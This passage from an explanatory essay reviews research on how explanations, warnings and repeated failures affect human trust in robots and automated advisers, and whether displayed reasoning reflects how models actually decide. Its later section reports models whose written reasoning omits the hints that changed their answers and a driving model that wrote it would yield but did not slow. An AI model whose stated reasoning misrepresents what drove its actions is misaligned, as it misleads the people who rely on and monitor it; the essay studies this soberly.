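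Participants answered 11 questions about the robot's ability, goodwill and integrity, on a scale from 1 to 7, at four points in the mission. After the turn, ratings fell in the group that received no updates from the robot and held steady in the group that did, leaving them 1.2 points apart. The updates didn't increase participants' workload.

Half of each group then learned that the mission had succeeded and the detour had brought them in two minutes early. The other half learned that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed. Kox and colleagues found no sign that the explanation softened the effect of failure, although they had expected it to. Success raised trust and failure lowered it by about the same amounts whether or not the robot had explained itself. At the end, the outcome made a difference of 1.6 points in trust and the explanation a difference of 0.8.

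The failure also showed that the robot's stated reason was wrong, since the riverbed had not fully dried. People who had heard that reason apparently didn't lower their ratings of the robot more than people who had heard nothing, as they might have if they felt misled. However, with groups of about 20, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

The robot's voice is a possible confound, because only the explaining robot spoke. Kox and colleagues replied that the same voice had made no difference on the training run, when everything went to plan. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't rule out that any calm voice reassures people when something strange happens.

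A reason prevented the fall in trust here but not in the firefighting game, perhaps because it protects trust against misunderstanding but not against loss. The detour looked wrong but had caused no loss when people first rated it. The firefighters needed help and didn't get it, and the failed mission was a further loss. On this view, the hospital robot's detour around the bed is only a misunderstanding, and a message on its screen should keep the nurse's trust where it was. If the robot spoils her samples, a message will probably not stop her trust from falling. However, the two experiments used different games and different questions, and nobody has varied misunderstanding and loss within one experiment of this kind.

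### Warning people in advance

An explanation can also come before anything goes wrong. In experiments from 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of a software aid. People trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable versions of it unless they had learned why it might err. Knowing this made people trust the aid and rely on it more, which kept them from overreacting to a few errors but also increased their trust when it wasn't warranted.

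Researchers tested forewarning in the second of two simulator experiments published in 2019, in which 47 people rode along a motorway in a simulated self-driving car. About half had learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They had also experienced such a stop during practice. The others knew only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. During the drive, the car malfunctioned for 23 people, pulling over and stopping. Their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

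| Drivers who met a malfunction | Before it | Straight after | Next rating | End of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not forewarned (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Forewarned (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Forewarning drivers nearly removed the dip in trust but made no difference to the final level. Drivers who got no warning had regained almost all their lost trust by the next rating. In the firefighting game, by contrast, the reason had little effect on the fall in trust and a large effect on the recovery. One difference is that the car's stop did no harm and the car then drove faultlessly, so even drivers who got no warning had little reason to keep distrusting it.

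The groups were very small, and the researchers didn't test directly whether the two dips differed. They found a significant dip and recovery in one group (p = .039) but not in the other (p = .199), which is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct test would give. Forewarned drivers had received a reason and a practice stop, and either could have helped. In the first experiment, all 31 drivers had practised an emergency stop without being told what caused it, and those who later met a malfunction still lost trust, from 5.69 to 5.06. The reason may therefore have helped more than the practice, though this assumes that drivers can be compared across two slightly different experiments.

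Drivers who had heard about the sensor problem trusted the car about as much at the start of the drive as those who hadn't (5.19 against 5.33, not a significant difference). If the informed drivers had taken this weakness into account, their trust should arguably have started a little lower, unless they had already assumed that the car would have some such fault. A manufacturer might still find it encouraging that disclosing the fault didn't significantly lower initial trust.

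### When the robot keeps failing

The firefighting robot's refusal, the military robot's detour and the car's malfunction each happened only once. Mistakes that recur, even occasionally, are harder to explain away.

In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), Wright, Chen and Lakhmani had people watch a simulated squad of soldiers and a small ground robot cross a training course. The soldiers always reacted correctly, but the robot sometimes misread the situation and did the wrong thing. Observers who had seen an error kept rating the robot as less reliable even when it made no more errors, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019). Their ratings improved slowly as the robot kept working, but they remained less confident in their own assessments for the rest of the trials. They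 also trusted the robot less than people who had seen no error. Seeing more of the robot's reasoning did not prevent this.

However, every version of the robot in the experiment showed its actions, the reasons for them and the expected results, and the more transparent version added the underlying logic. This extra detail raised trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information, but not in its other tasks. Wright and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a fuller account doesn't undo an error's effect on trust, but no evidence about how people would have reacted to a robot that explained nothing. It also isn't clear that the observers were wrong to stay cautious, since a few runs without errors don't show that a robot has stopped misjudging situations.

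*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a December 2025 study with 30 students and a physical four-legged robot, shows the effect of a second failure most clearly. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in the store in the other. In each task it succeeded once and then failed once. After each failure it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. It did not explain why it had failed, so this was an attempt to repair trust without transparency.

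On a scale from 0 to 100, trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when the delivery failed and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, it fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and rose to 61.8, recovering 38%. Every participant received the apology, so the researchers can't say how much trust would have returned without it once the first annoyance had passed. After the apology, people again found the robot pleasant and communicative, but their ratings of its competence recovered only partly.

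After one failure, 90% of the students were willing to give the robot another task of the same kind, but after two, only 63% were. Average trust fell only slightly, from 65.2 after the first task to 61.0 after the second. A small drop in trust can evidently accompany a large drop in willingness to rely on a robot, perhaps because many people were already close to giving up on it. Those who had given up commonly remarked that the robot had made two errors in two simple tasks.

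Several of the students with a low opinion of robots would have preferred a transparent explanation or prompt corrective action. The researchers suggested that after two failures a robot should start showing its evidence, such as a photograph of the bricks it had counted, and ask a person to confirm the result. They didn't test this, and an earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt it. *When Robots Say No* describes this 2023 experiment, in which Esterwood and Robert tried apologies, denials, promises and explanations on people whose robot repeatedly failed. None of the four fully restored trust. The robot may have failed again before people's trust had time to recover, in which case the result reflects how often it failed more than what it said afterwards.

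### Four messages from the hospital robot

How an explanation should affect a person's trust depends on what they can learn from it about the robot's next attempt. Suppose the hospital robot leaves a set of blood samples outside the laboratory, where they spoil, and that it has now failed on 10 of its last 100 deliveries. All the numbers are invented. Each failure counts as 2, as before, so the nurse's tally is 92 good and 22 bad, and her trust is 0.81.

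The robot's screen might show a cause that somebody can correct: "Laboratory east door locked since last month. Map now updated." If eight of the ten failures happened at that door, they are weak evidence of how the robot will perform with the right map. The nurse can remove those eight from her bad total, which drops from 22 to 6, and her trust rises to 0.94. This explanation should restore trust, and can even raise it above its level before the samples spoiled.

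It should do so only if the correction works, which further deliveries will test. Suppose she is 90% sure that the new map has solved the problem. The robot should fail on about 2% of deliveries if it has and about 10% if it hasn't. One failure after the update would lower her confidence in the new map to 64%, and a second would lower it to 26%. Trust may be hard to rebuild after repeated failures partly because each one also casts doubt on the last explanation.

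The screen might instead show a general weakness, such as "Camera often misses glass doors." Suppose that 20 of the 100 deliveries went through glass doors and that all ten failures were among them. The robot then succeeds half the time on those routes and every time elsewhere. The nurse's trust should fall sharply for routes with glass doors and rise for the others. She would carry the samples herself on the glass-door routes and stop worrying about the rest. If a researcher asked her only how much she trusted the robot overall, her answer might not change, and the explanation would seem to have failed to repair her trust even though it helped her decide when to use the robot.

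A third message only gives an excuse: "Sorry, the corridors were difficult today." It doesn't describe a condition she could recognise tomorrow or a change anyone has made. She can't predict the robot's failures any better than before, so her trust should stay at 0.81.

The excuse may work rather well in practice. *When Robots Say No* also reports a 2024 experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained why in different ways. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it worst. Outside causes are sometimes real, as when a power cut stops the lifts, and a robot should then report them. But a company that chose its robot's messages by how much trust they restored would have it blame outside circumstances every time, even when they weren't the cause. Kox argues that the aim is trust that matches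 how trustworthy the machine is, not as much trust as possible. If a real failure has no known cause and hasn't been fixed, it may be right not to restore any trust.

A refusal calls for a different judgement from an error, because the robot may be working correctly. If the screen reads "Taking emergency blood to theatre first, back in ten minutes", the nurse learns that the robot puts the emergency ahead of her request. If she agrees with that priority, she has no reason to think less of the robot. She should still expect it to put her second in the next emergency, and keep another way of sending urgent samples. She can also check whether the robot is back in ten minutes.

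## Whether the trust gained is deserved

An explanation can raise trust, or restore it after an error, whether or not the robot deserves it. In Luo and colleagues' treasure game, trust rose when players could see the adviser's reasons, but their scores didn't change. A better test of whether trust is deserved uses an adviser that is sometimes wrong, so that researchers can count how often people accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice.

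### Four hundred recommendations

Suppose the hospital robot recommends, for each set of samples, that the nurse let it make the delivery. If she refuses, she carries the samples herself. Out of 400 recommendations, 300 are correct and 100 are wrong because the robot would arrive too late for the test. The hospital then adds a screen that shows the robot's reasons, and the robot makes another 400 recommendations, again with 300 correct and 100 wrong.

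| | Without the screen | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 300) | 210 | 255 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | 60 | 45 |
| Right decisions (of 400) | 270 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 55 |

The nurse makes 30 more right decisions with the screen but also accepts 15 more errors. The rise to 300 right decisions doesn't show that she read the reasons, because she would have made just as many by accepting every recommendation without looking.

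Two things could have changed. She may have become better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, or she may simply agree more often with both. Researchers separate these with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell real signals from noise. It uses two quantities:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × (z(share of correct advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted))

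Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 40% becomes −0.253. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a stronger tendency to agree, whatever the quality of the advice.

Without the screen, the nurse accepts 70% of correct and 40% of wrong recommendations, which gives a discrimination (d′) of 0.78 and a criterion (c) of −0.14. With it, she accepts 85% and 55%, so d′ rises a little to 0.91 while c drops to −0.58. If d′ had stayed at 0.78 and only c had changed, she would have accepted about 250 correct recommendations and rejected about 42 wrong ones. More than 20 of her 30 additional right decisions therefore came from accepting recommendations more often.

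Whether this exchange does harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose an unnecessary walk to the laboratory takes the nurse 5 minutes and a late sample means 30 minutes of repeated work. Without the screen, her mistakes waste 90 × 5 + 40 × 30 = 1,650 minutes. With it, they waste 45 × 5 + 55 × 30 = 1,875 minutes, so the hospital loses time even though she is right more often. If a late sample wasted only 10 minutes, the total would fall from 850 to 775. The break-even point is 15 minutes, three times the length of a walk, because she accepts three more correct recommendations for every extra error. Where an error could injure a patient, three more correct decisions do not justify one extra error.

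More agreement can also help people. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from software that gave the right direction 87.5% of the time. Students in an earlier experiment had followed similar advice only 71% of the time. In the new experiment, the software also took the rules of navigation into account, and the instructions explained this. Students followed the advice more often and steered more safely. But the software had changed along with the explanation, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

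Pharmer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how much students trusted the software and how often they followed it. They also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more.

### Two hundred missions

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment that measured all of this together, using a software adviser in a simulation. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles. They had to weigh how soon each would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would burn, and adjust for conditions such as rain along its path. The adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to decide, and then saw whether they and the adviser had been right.

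For 100 missions, the display showed only how heavily the adviser weighted each measure. For the other 100, it also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each measure, how it had calculated the scores and which conditions it had counted. Half the students had this fuller display first. Students could use the fuller display to catch mistakes. If the adviser had left rain out, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph. A mistake in the graph didn't always make the recommendation wrong, so students couldn't just reject the advice whenever they found one.

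| | Basic display | With the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

Every difference was significant except the one for wrong advice. One table in the paper swaps the two figures for correct advice, but the more detailed results confirm the rise. Right decisions increased from about 82 to 86 per 100 missions, almost entirely because students accepted more correct advice. They accepted wrong advice in about seven missions either way.

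Although the students caught no more errors, they became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, with d′ rising from 1.81 to 2.15, and also more inclined to agree. If they had only become more inclined to agree, accepting 91% of correct advice would have meant rejecting only about 63% of wrong advice, going by the group averages, but they still rejected 73%. The display seems to have helped them check the advice just enough to offset their greater readiness to follow it.

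It's less clear that the adviser deserved the extra trust. Before the main experiment, the students completed 20 practice missions alone and chose correctly on about 83% of them. They did no better with the adviser's basic display, and only three or four percentage points better when the display showed its reasoning. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the unaided missions came first. The adviser was right 75% of the time, less often than the students were on their own, so it makes sense that their trust stayed below the middle of the scale. Seeing the reasoning made the adviser more useful to them, which is a fair reason to trust it a little more. But the adviser was wrong equally often with either display, and the students were no better at rejecting its wrong advice when they saw the reasoning.

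About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers had explained meant 90% and 60%. This information made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although students clearly paid attention to it. When the adviser was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of its correct advice and rejected 74% of its wrong advice. When it was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its correct advice but rejected only 64% of its wrong advice. Students were least likely to catch these highly confident errors, which occurred in about five of every 100 missions.

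In Wang and colleagues' building searches, by contrast, people made far better decisions when a faulty robot stated its confidence. They had no other warning that the robot's verdict might be wrong, while the students could check each mission themselves. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests another reason the results differ. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on their aircraft, but the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. When advice is right 60% of the time, always rejecting it discards more good advice than bad.

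### More agreement, but few more errors caught

Earlier experiments with similar vehicle tasks had produced the same uneven gain, or worse results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two, by Tatasciore and colleagues in 2023 and Tatasciore and Loft in 2024, in which transparency helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice, but mostly by getting them to accept correct advice. People also agreed with the adviser more. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people who saw more of the reasoning rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling it from correct advice.

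Gegoff and colleagues found in 2023 that the result depended on how reliable people expected the adviser to be. They told participants its reliability before each block of missions. Seeing the adviser's reasoning helped people catch errors when it was less reliable but not when it was more reliable, perhaps because they then hardly looked at the reasoning. The nurse may likewise read the robot's screen most carefully in her first weeks and barely glance at it after 200 good deliveries, when her trust is highest.

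Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, combined six of their group's experiments. On average, people who saw the adviser's reasoning accepted more of its correct advice, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the adviser more. They also agreed with it more overall and did not reject significantly more of its wrong advice. All six experiments used much the same task, so the results are good evidence about that task but weaker evidence about hospital robots. The analysis seems to leave out Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment, since people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice improved in all four of the earlier experiments it includes.

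Tatasciore and colleagues tried to solve the problem by letting people choose when to see the reasoning, assuming that someone who asks for information will read it properly. In their two new experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants asked for it on only 39% and 43% of missions, even though there was no penalty for asking. About a fifth never asked. In the first experiment, participants asked more often on missions they thought difficult, but not on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate in either experiment.

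### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of the wider research disagree about whether transparency improves performance. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments in 2022 and found a promising trend towards better performance and a better grasp of the situation, with no extra workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task and the kind of system. Their narrative review, which became part of the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes the direction of the findings without calculating an average effect.

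*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) has the most favourable result. Pharmer and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that analysis, report that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed. It also made people depend more on the automation.

Rajabiyazdi (2023) was much more sceptical in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, finding "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". She identified 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured performance. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she combined the results of ten comparable experiments and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

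Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each review counted. Rajabiyazdi lists 81 studies in the review by Sargent and colleagues, but no stated basis for comparing them. Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how the software worked as "transparency". Rajabiyazdi accepted only randomised experiments that revealed information about the automation, and grouped them by how many types of information they added. This made the comparison fairer but left few studies. She also assumed that the true effect differs between studies, which makes an average from ten studies fairly uncertain. Her review could therefore have failed to show an average benefit even if there is one.

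Neither result is final. When Rajabiyazdi presented the work in October 2023, she had not yet checked the quality of the studies or whether researchers had tended to publish only favourable results. If they had, the true effect is smaller than the published studies suggest. Her own experiment also found no benefit from showing how software had judged the condition of hydraulic parts, but it included only 24 students and could easily have missed a modest benefit.

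The invented nurse suggests another source of disagreement. When advice is mostly right, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their overall accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when to doubt it. The same display could lower accuracy when the advice is mostly wrong. The result of a review that combines overall accuracy scores therefore depends partly on how good the advisers were. Sargent and colleagues found that both accuracy and dependence rose, which is consistent with some of the accuracy gain coming from greater agreement but doesn't prove it. Reviews would be more useful if they reported results for correct and wrong advice separately, as Tatasciore and colleagues did.

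### A robot in the smoke

Experience should correct some of this, but a well-known experiment with a physical robot suggests that people may keep relying on a robot that has just failed.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* The robot guided half the participants efficiently. With the others, it went into the wrong room and drove in circles before reaching the right one. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through, and all 26 followed it.

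Robinette and colleagues then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot. In small follow-up groups, it appeared to break down or gave obviously bad directions during the emergency. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* gives the sizes of two of these groups as five and six. Even when the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants across all the groups followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit.

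Some participants may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. Wagner reports that few noticed the exit sign, because they were concentrating on the robot, and that participants didn't find the emergency very realistic. Someone who suspects that a fire is staged risks little by following the robot. But many said they trusted the robot, and Georgia Tech reports that the researchers guessed it had become an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people who had seen a robot make mistakes did not trust it afterwards.

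The evidence that bad experience made no difference comes from just 13 people, who had each seen the robot perform poorly once. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusals about 5% of the time. So the experiment can't show that experience has no effect, but it does show that most people will follow a robot minutes after watching it get lost, at least when they are under pressure and it offers the most obvious way out. Eight years later, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024) still reported that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't.

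The robot in the smoke didn't explain itself, and it is hard to say whether an explanation would have made people more careful. Wagner describes a 2017 experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot tried to get students to let it through a secure door. When it had an excuse for being there, 80% opened the door. People who had doubts about the robot didn't always act on them. Of the 15 students who said afterwards that they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 had let it in.

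### Deciding before the advice appears

Telling people about a machine's weaknesses may not make them more careful either, since the warning in Ventura and colleagues' melanoma study was associated with higher trust in individual predictions. Another remedy is to ask people to make their own decision before they see the advice. The nurse would look at the corridor plan and the time of the test, choose whether to send the samples with the robot, and only then see its recommendation. She could compare it with her own choice and look more closely if the two differed.

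The practice missions in the 2024 vehicle study allow a rough estimate of what this could achieve. Students working alone were right about 83% of the time, and the adviser was right 75% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, a student and the adviser would agree on the right answer in about 62 of 100 missions, agree on the wrong one in about four, and disagree in the remaining 34 or so. The student would need to reconsider only about a third of the missions, and disagreement would flag every mistake except the four they shared.

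The result then depends on how well people settle the disagreements. If students always kept their first answer, they would make 83 right decisions, fewer than the 86 or so they made when they could see the adviser's reasoning. If they always gave way to the adviser, they would be back at 75. To do better than they did when they could see the reasoning, they would have to settle nearly three-quarters of the disagreements correctly. Always keeping their first answer would settle only about 62% correctly, so the remedy works only if people reconsider their decision when they disagree with the adviser. The adviser's reasoning might be most useful at that point.

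Having people decide before they see the robot's advice would probably take about a third longer, even before anyone reconsidered. Students took about 14 seconds to reach a correct decision alone, compared with 10.7 seconds when they had the recommendation and the reasoning together. Practice would probably shorten the delay, but people would still be doing the whole task themselves, and an adviser is meant largely to spare them that work. In an emergency such as a fire, people would need to have chosen an exit beforehand.

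A pause before the advice doesn't seem to be enough. In their first experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave students six seconds to study each mission, then asked how difficult it looked before showing a recommendation. The vehicles' scores were hidden during this early look, so students couldn't yet choose between vehicles. Seeing the reasoning didn't lead them to reject more wrong advice, and it no longer helped them tell right advice from wrong. The researchers suspected that the early look might have weakened the display's benefit. They removed the early look in the second experiment, and the benefit partly returned. But they also stopped mixing displays with and without the reasoning from one mission to the next, so either change could be responsible.

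In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), additional information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. This gives some reason to doubt that a possible compromise, showing the reasoning early while holding back the recommendation, would help people with their first decision.

A hospital could limit the extra work by asking staff for a first decision only when a wrong delivery would do serious harm, such as when a sample is hard to replace. It probably shouldn't let staff judge when the extra care is worthwhile, since the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study didn't ask for the reasoning more often when the stakes were higher.

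## Whether the reasoning a robot displays is the reasoning it used

The nurse's screen showed the numbers that the planning software had used to choose the detour. Many newer robots never calculate a list of options that designers could display, so any reasons they show have to come from somewhere else.

### From calculated reasons to written ones

Engineers wrote the rules or mathematical models for older robots, so a program could report the values in them directly, as Wang and colleagues' sentence templates did. Many current robots instead run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that has learned from examples to turn camera images and written or spoken instructions into movements. Its calculations involve billions of numbers, none of them labelled "bed" or "detour".

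Some of these models also write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they act, which a nurse would find easier to read than a table of costs. But the network learned to write these sentences from examples of good explanations, and it could have done so without learning to describe its own calculations.

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model of this kind for self-driving cars. The model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent movements and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. It then writes what NVIDIA calls a "Chain of Causation", a short text that links a driving decision, such as yielding or changing lanes, to the reasons for it in the scene. Finally, it predicts the car's position at every tenth of a second for the next 6.4 seconds.

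NVIDIA chose the labels for the examples from a fixed list of driving decisions and required the causes to be visible before the decision. This ruled out vague advice such as "be cautious" and explanations that relied on something the car had not yet seen.

The text influences the path, because each stage of the model uses everything that came before it. But the path also depends directly on the images and the car's recent movements. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the part that plots the path can use the network's internal record of all its inputs as well as the text. The model could therefore write about a pedestrian but steer by something else in the picture.

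NVIDIA reported that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that predicted only paths. That is a good reason to have the model write out its reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model used the reasoning it wrote. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish "functional" reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action.

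A reader also can't tell from how plausible an explanation sounds whether it is faithful, that is, whether it names the factors that produced the action. Any nurse who can see a bed will find "Bed in the way, detour is quicker than waiting" plausible, but the explanation is faithful only if the bed and the expected delay made the robot turn round.

### Taking the bed away

Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes and cites a fallen tree. If the tree was the reason, the car should stay in its lane once the tree is gone. A technician could test the hospital robot in the same way. Suppose the robot now runs on a vision-language-action model, which may not act identically every time. The technician therefore repeats each test 20 times, keeping the robot's battery, load and destination the same. With the bed in place and the lights on, the robot takes the detour 18 times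 out of 20 and cites the bed each time. The table gives possible results of two further tests.

| Change | Detours (of 20) | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed removed | 17 | The bed made little difference | Whether the bed would have been enough by itself |
| Bed removed | 2 | The bed mattered here | Which feature of the bed mattered, and whether the expected delay did |
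| Lights dimmed, bed in place | 5 | The explanation left out something important | Whether the bed mattered too |
| Lights dimmed, bed in place | 18 | Lighting made little difference here | Every other factor that the explanation didn't mention |

The result in the first row does not prove that the explanation was false, because an action can have two sufficient causes. If a low battery was also enough to send the robot past the charging point in the next corridor, the robot would take the detour with or without the bed. The explanation would then be incomplete rather than invented. The technician could check this by charging the battery and repeating the test.

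The result in the second row is encouraging, but the network might turn away from any large white object. The expected delay in its displayed reasoning might also have no effect on its choice. Putting a white laundry cart in the corridor would test the first possibility. A porter could take hold of the bed to test the second, since that should make waiting quicker than the detour.

An explanation can leave out some factors without being worse for it. The robot's choice also depended on the next corridor having a floor, but the screen doesn't need to mention that. Leaving out lighting does count against the explanation, because lighting varies from day to day and a nurse could use the information. A technician can show that an explanation is unfaithful but can't prove that it is completely faithful, because there is always another factor to test.

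The technician could also leave the corridor as it is and change the robot's written reasoning to "Corridor clear, carry on". If the robot still turns round, the text wasn't controlling its action. The original text might still have been accurate, just as a passenger can correctly say why the driver braked without having touched the pedal. Foutter and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires the robot to produce its action through the text. Accurate text could be enough for a nurse who only wants to know what the robot responds to.

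### What the tests have found

The best-known measurements come from language models rather than robots. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. *CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, and that faithfulness was 44% lower on harder questions.

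These figures concern planted hints and not everything else that shaped the answers, so Temel goes too far in concluding that models describe their real decision processes only 25–39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested, but they are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

For robots, the most relevant tests from 2026 involve driving models. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, to each of 66 street scenes. They compared Alpamayo-1.5, from the same family as Alpamayo-R1, with their own model, which they had trained to keep its reasoning consistent. Google's Gemini model then judged whether each driving model's text and path responded appropriately. The table converts the researchers' percentages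 into approximate numbers of scenes.

| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both responded and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Foutter and colleagues' model | 12 | 21 | 5 |

In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. Its text responded to the hazard in about 11 scenes, and its path matched the text in only about three of those. In most scenes neither the text nor the path responded, which means the model failed to recognise the hazard, so those scenes can't be used to judge faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues report an improvement of 1.6 times as many matching responses, but that is a difference of five scenes to three. They also caution that none of the models had trained on generated images, so the results give only a rough indication.

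Their evidence that training can make reasoning more consistent is stronger. On about 20,000 ordinary driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of their model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a version trained only to predict accurate paths. The checks covered whether the text matched the scene, whether its steps followed from one another and whether the path matched the text. The consistent model's paths were about 4% less accurate. Gemini labelled the training examples and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's own criteria for consistency, although its judgements mostly matched those of four people who checked 100 examples.

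Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not the same as faithfulness. A model could describe the scene correctly, reason sensibly and take the action it described, yet compute its path without using the text.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts that called for conflicting manoeuvres, and the car's predicted path didn't change. This is the most direct evidence that the text didn't determine that path, but it comes from a single scene.

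Most of their study tested whether driving models understand causes. They gave 13 models, including three general-purpose ones, 7,285 questions about real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and random guessing would have scored 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored only 36.9%, although its predicted paths were the fourth most accurate. Its score may be low partly because badly formatted answers counted as wrong.

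Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with errors in the predicted paths (r = −0.1). Thirteen models are too few to exclude a moderate relationship, and answering questions about causes isn't the same as explaining one's own action. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a car that drives well through a junction understands it, or that a car that describes the junction correctly will drive through it well.

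By contrast, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that replacing the written reasoning of a simulated robot arm changed what the arm did. All ten of its main tasks took place in the same scene, so only words could indicate which one to do. A driving model can get most of the information it needs from images, which may be why it can work without its written reasoning. Whether written reasoning affects what a robot does therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so a hospital would have to test the robot it was buying.

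### Eight hundred readers

A nurse can't run these tests while working with a robot. She can only read the reasoning it displays, and people often miss mistakes even when they are visible in the text.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied this in November 2025 with 800 online participants and no robot. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Half of the verdicts matched the answers in the collection the situations came from.

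The researchers started with sound reasoning and made flawed versions of it. Some left out an important step, some contradicted themselves, and some added a detail that wasn't in the picture or description. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "obvious" in another. Each participant said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system to make similar judgements.

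| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were worst at noticing missing steps, which were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six current models. A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because it isn't on the page, so the reader has to think of it herself. Some participants may also have thought the step too obvious to state. The 39.4% is less impressive than it looks, since 15.5% reported an error when there wasn't one.

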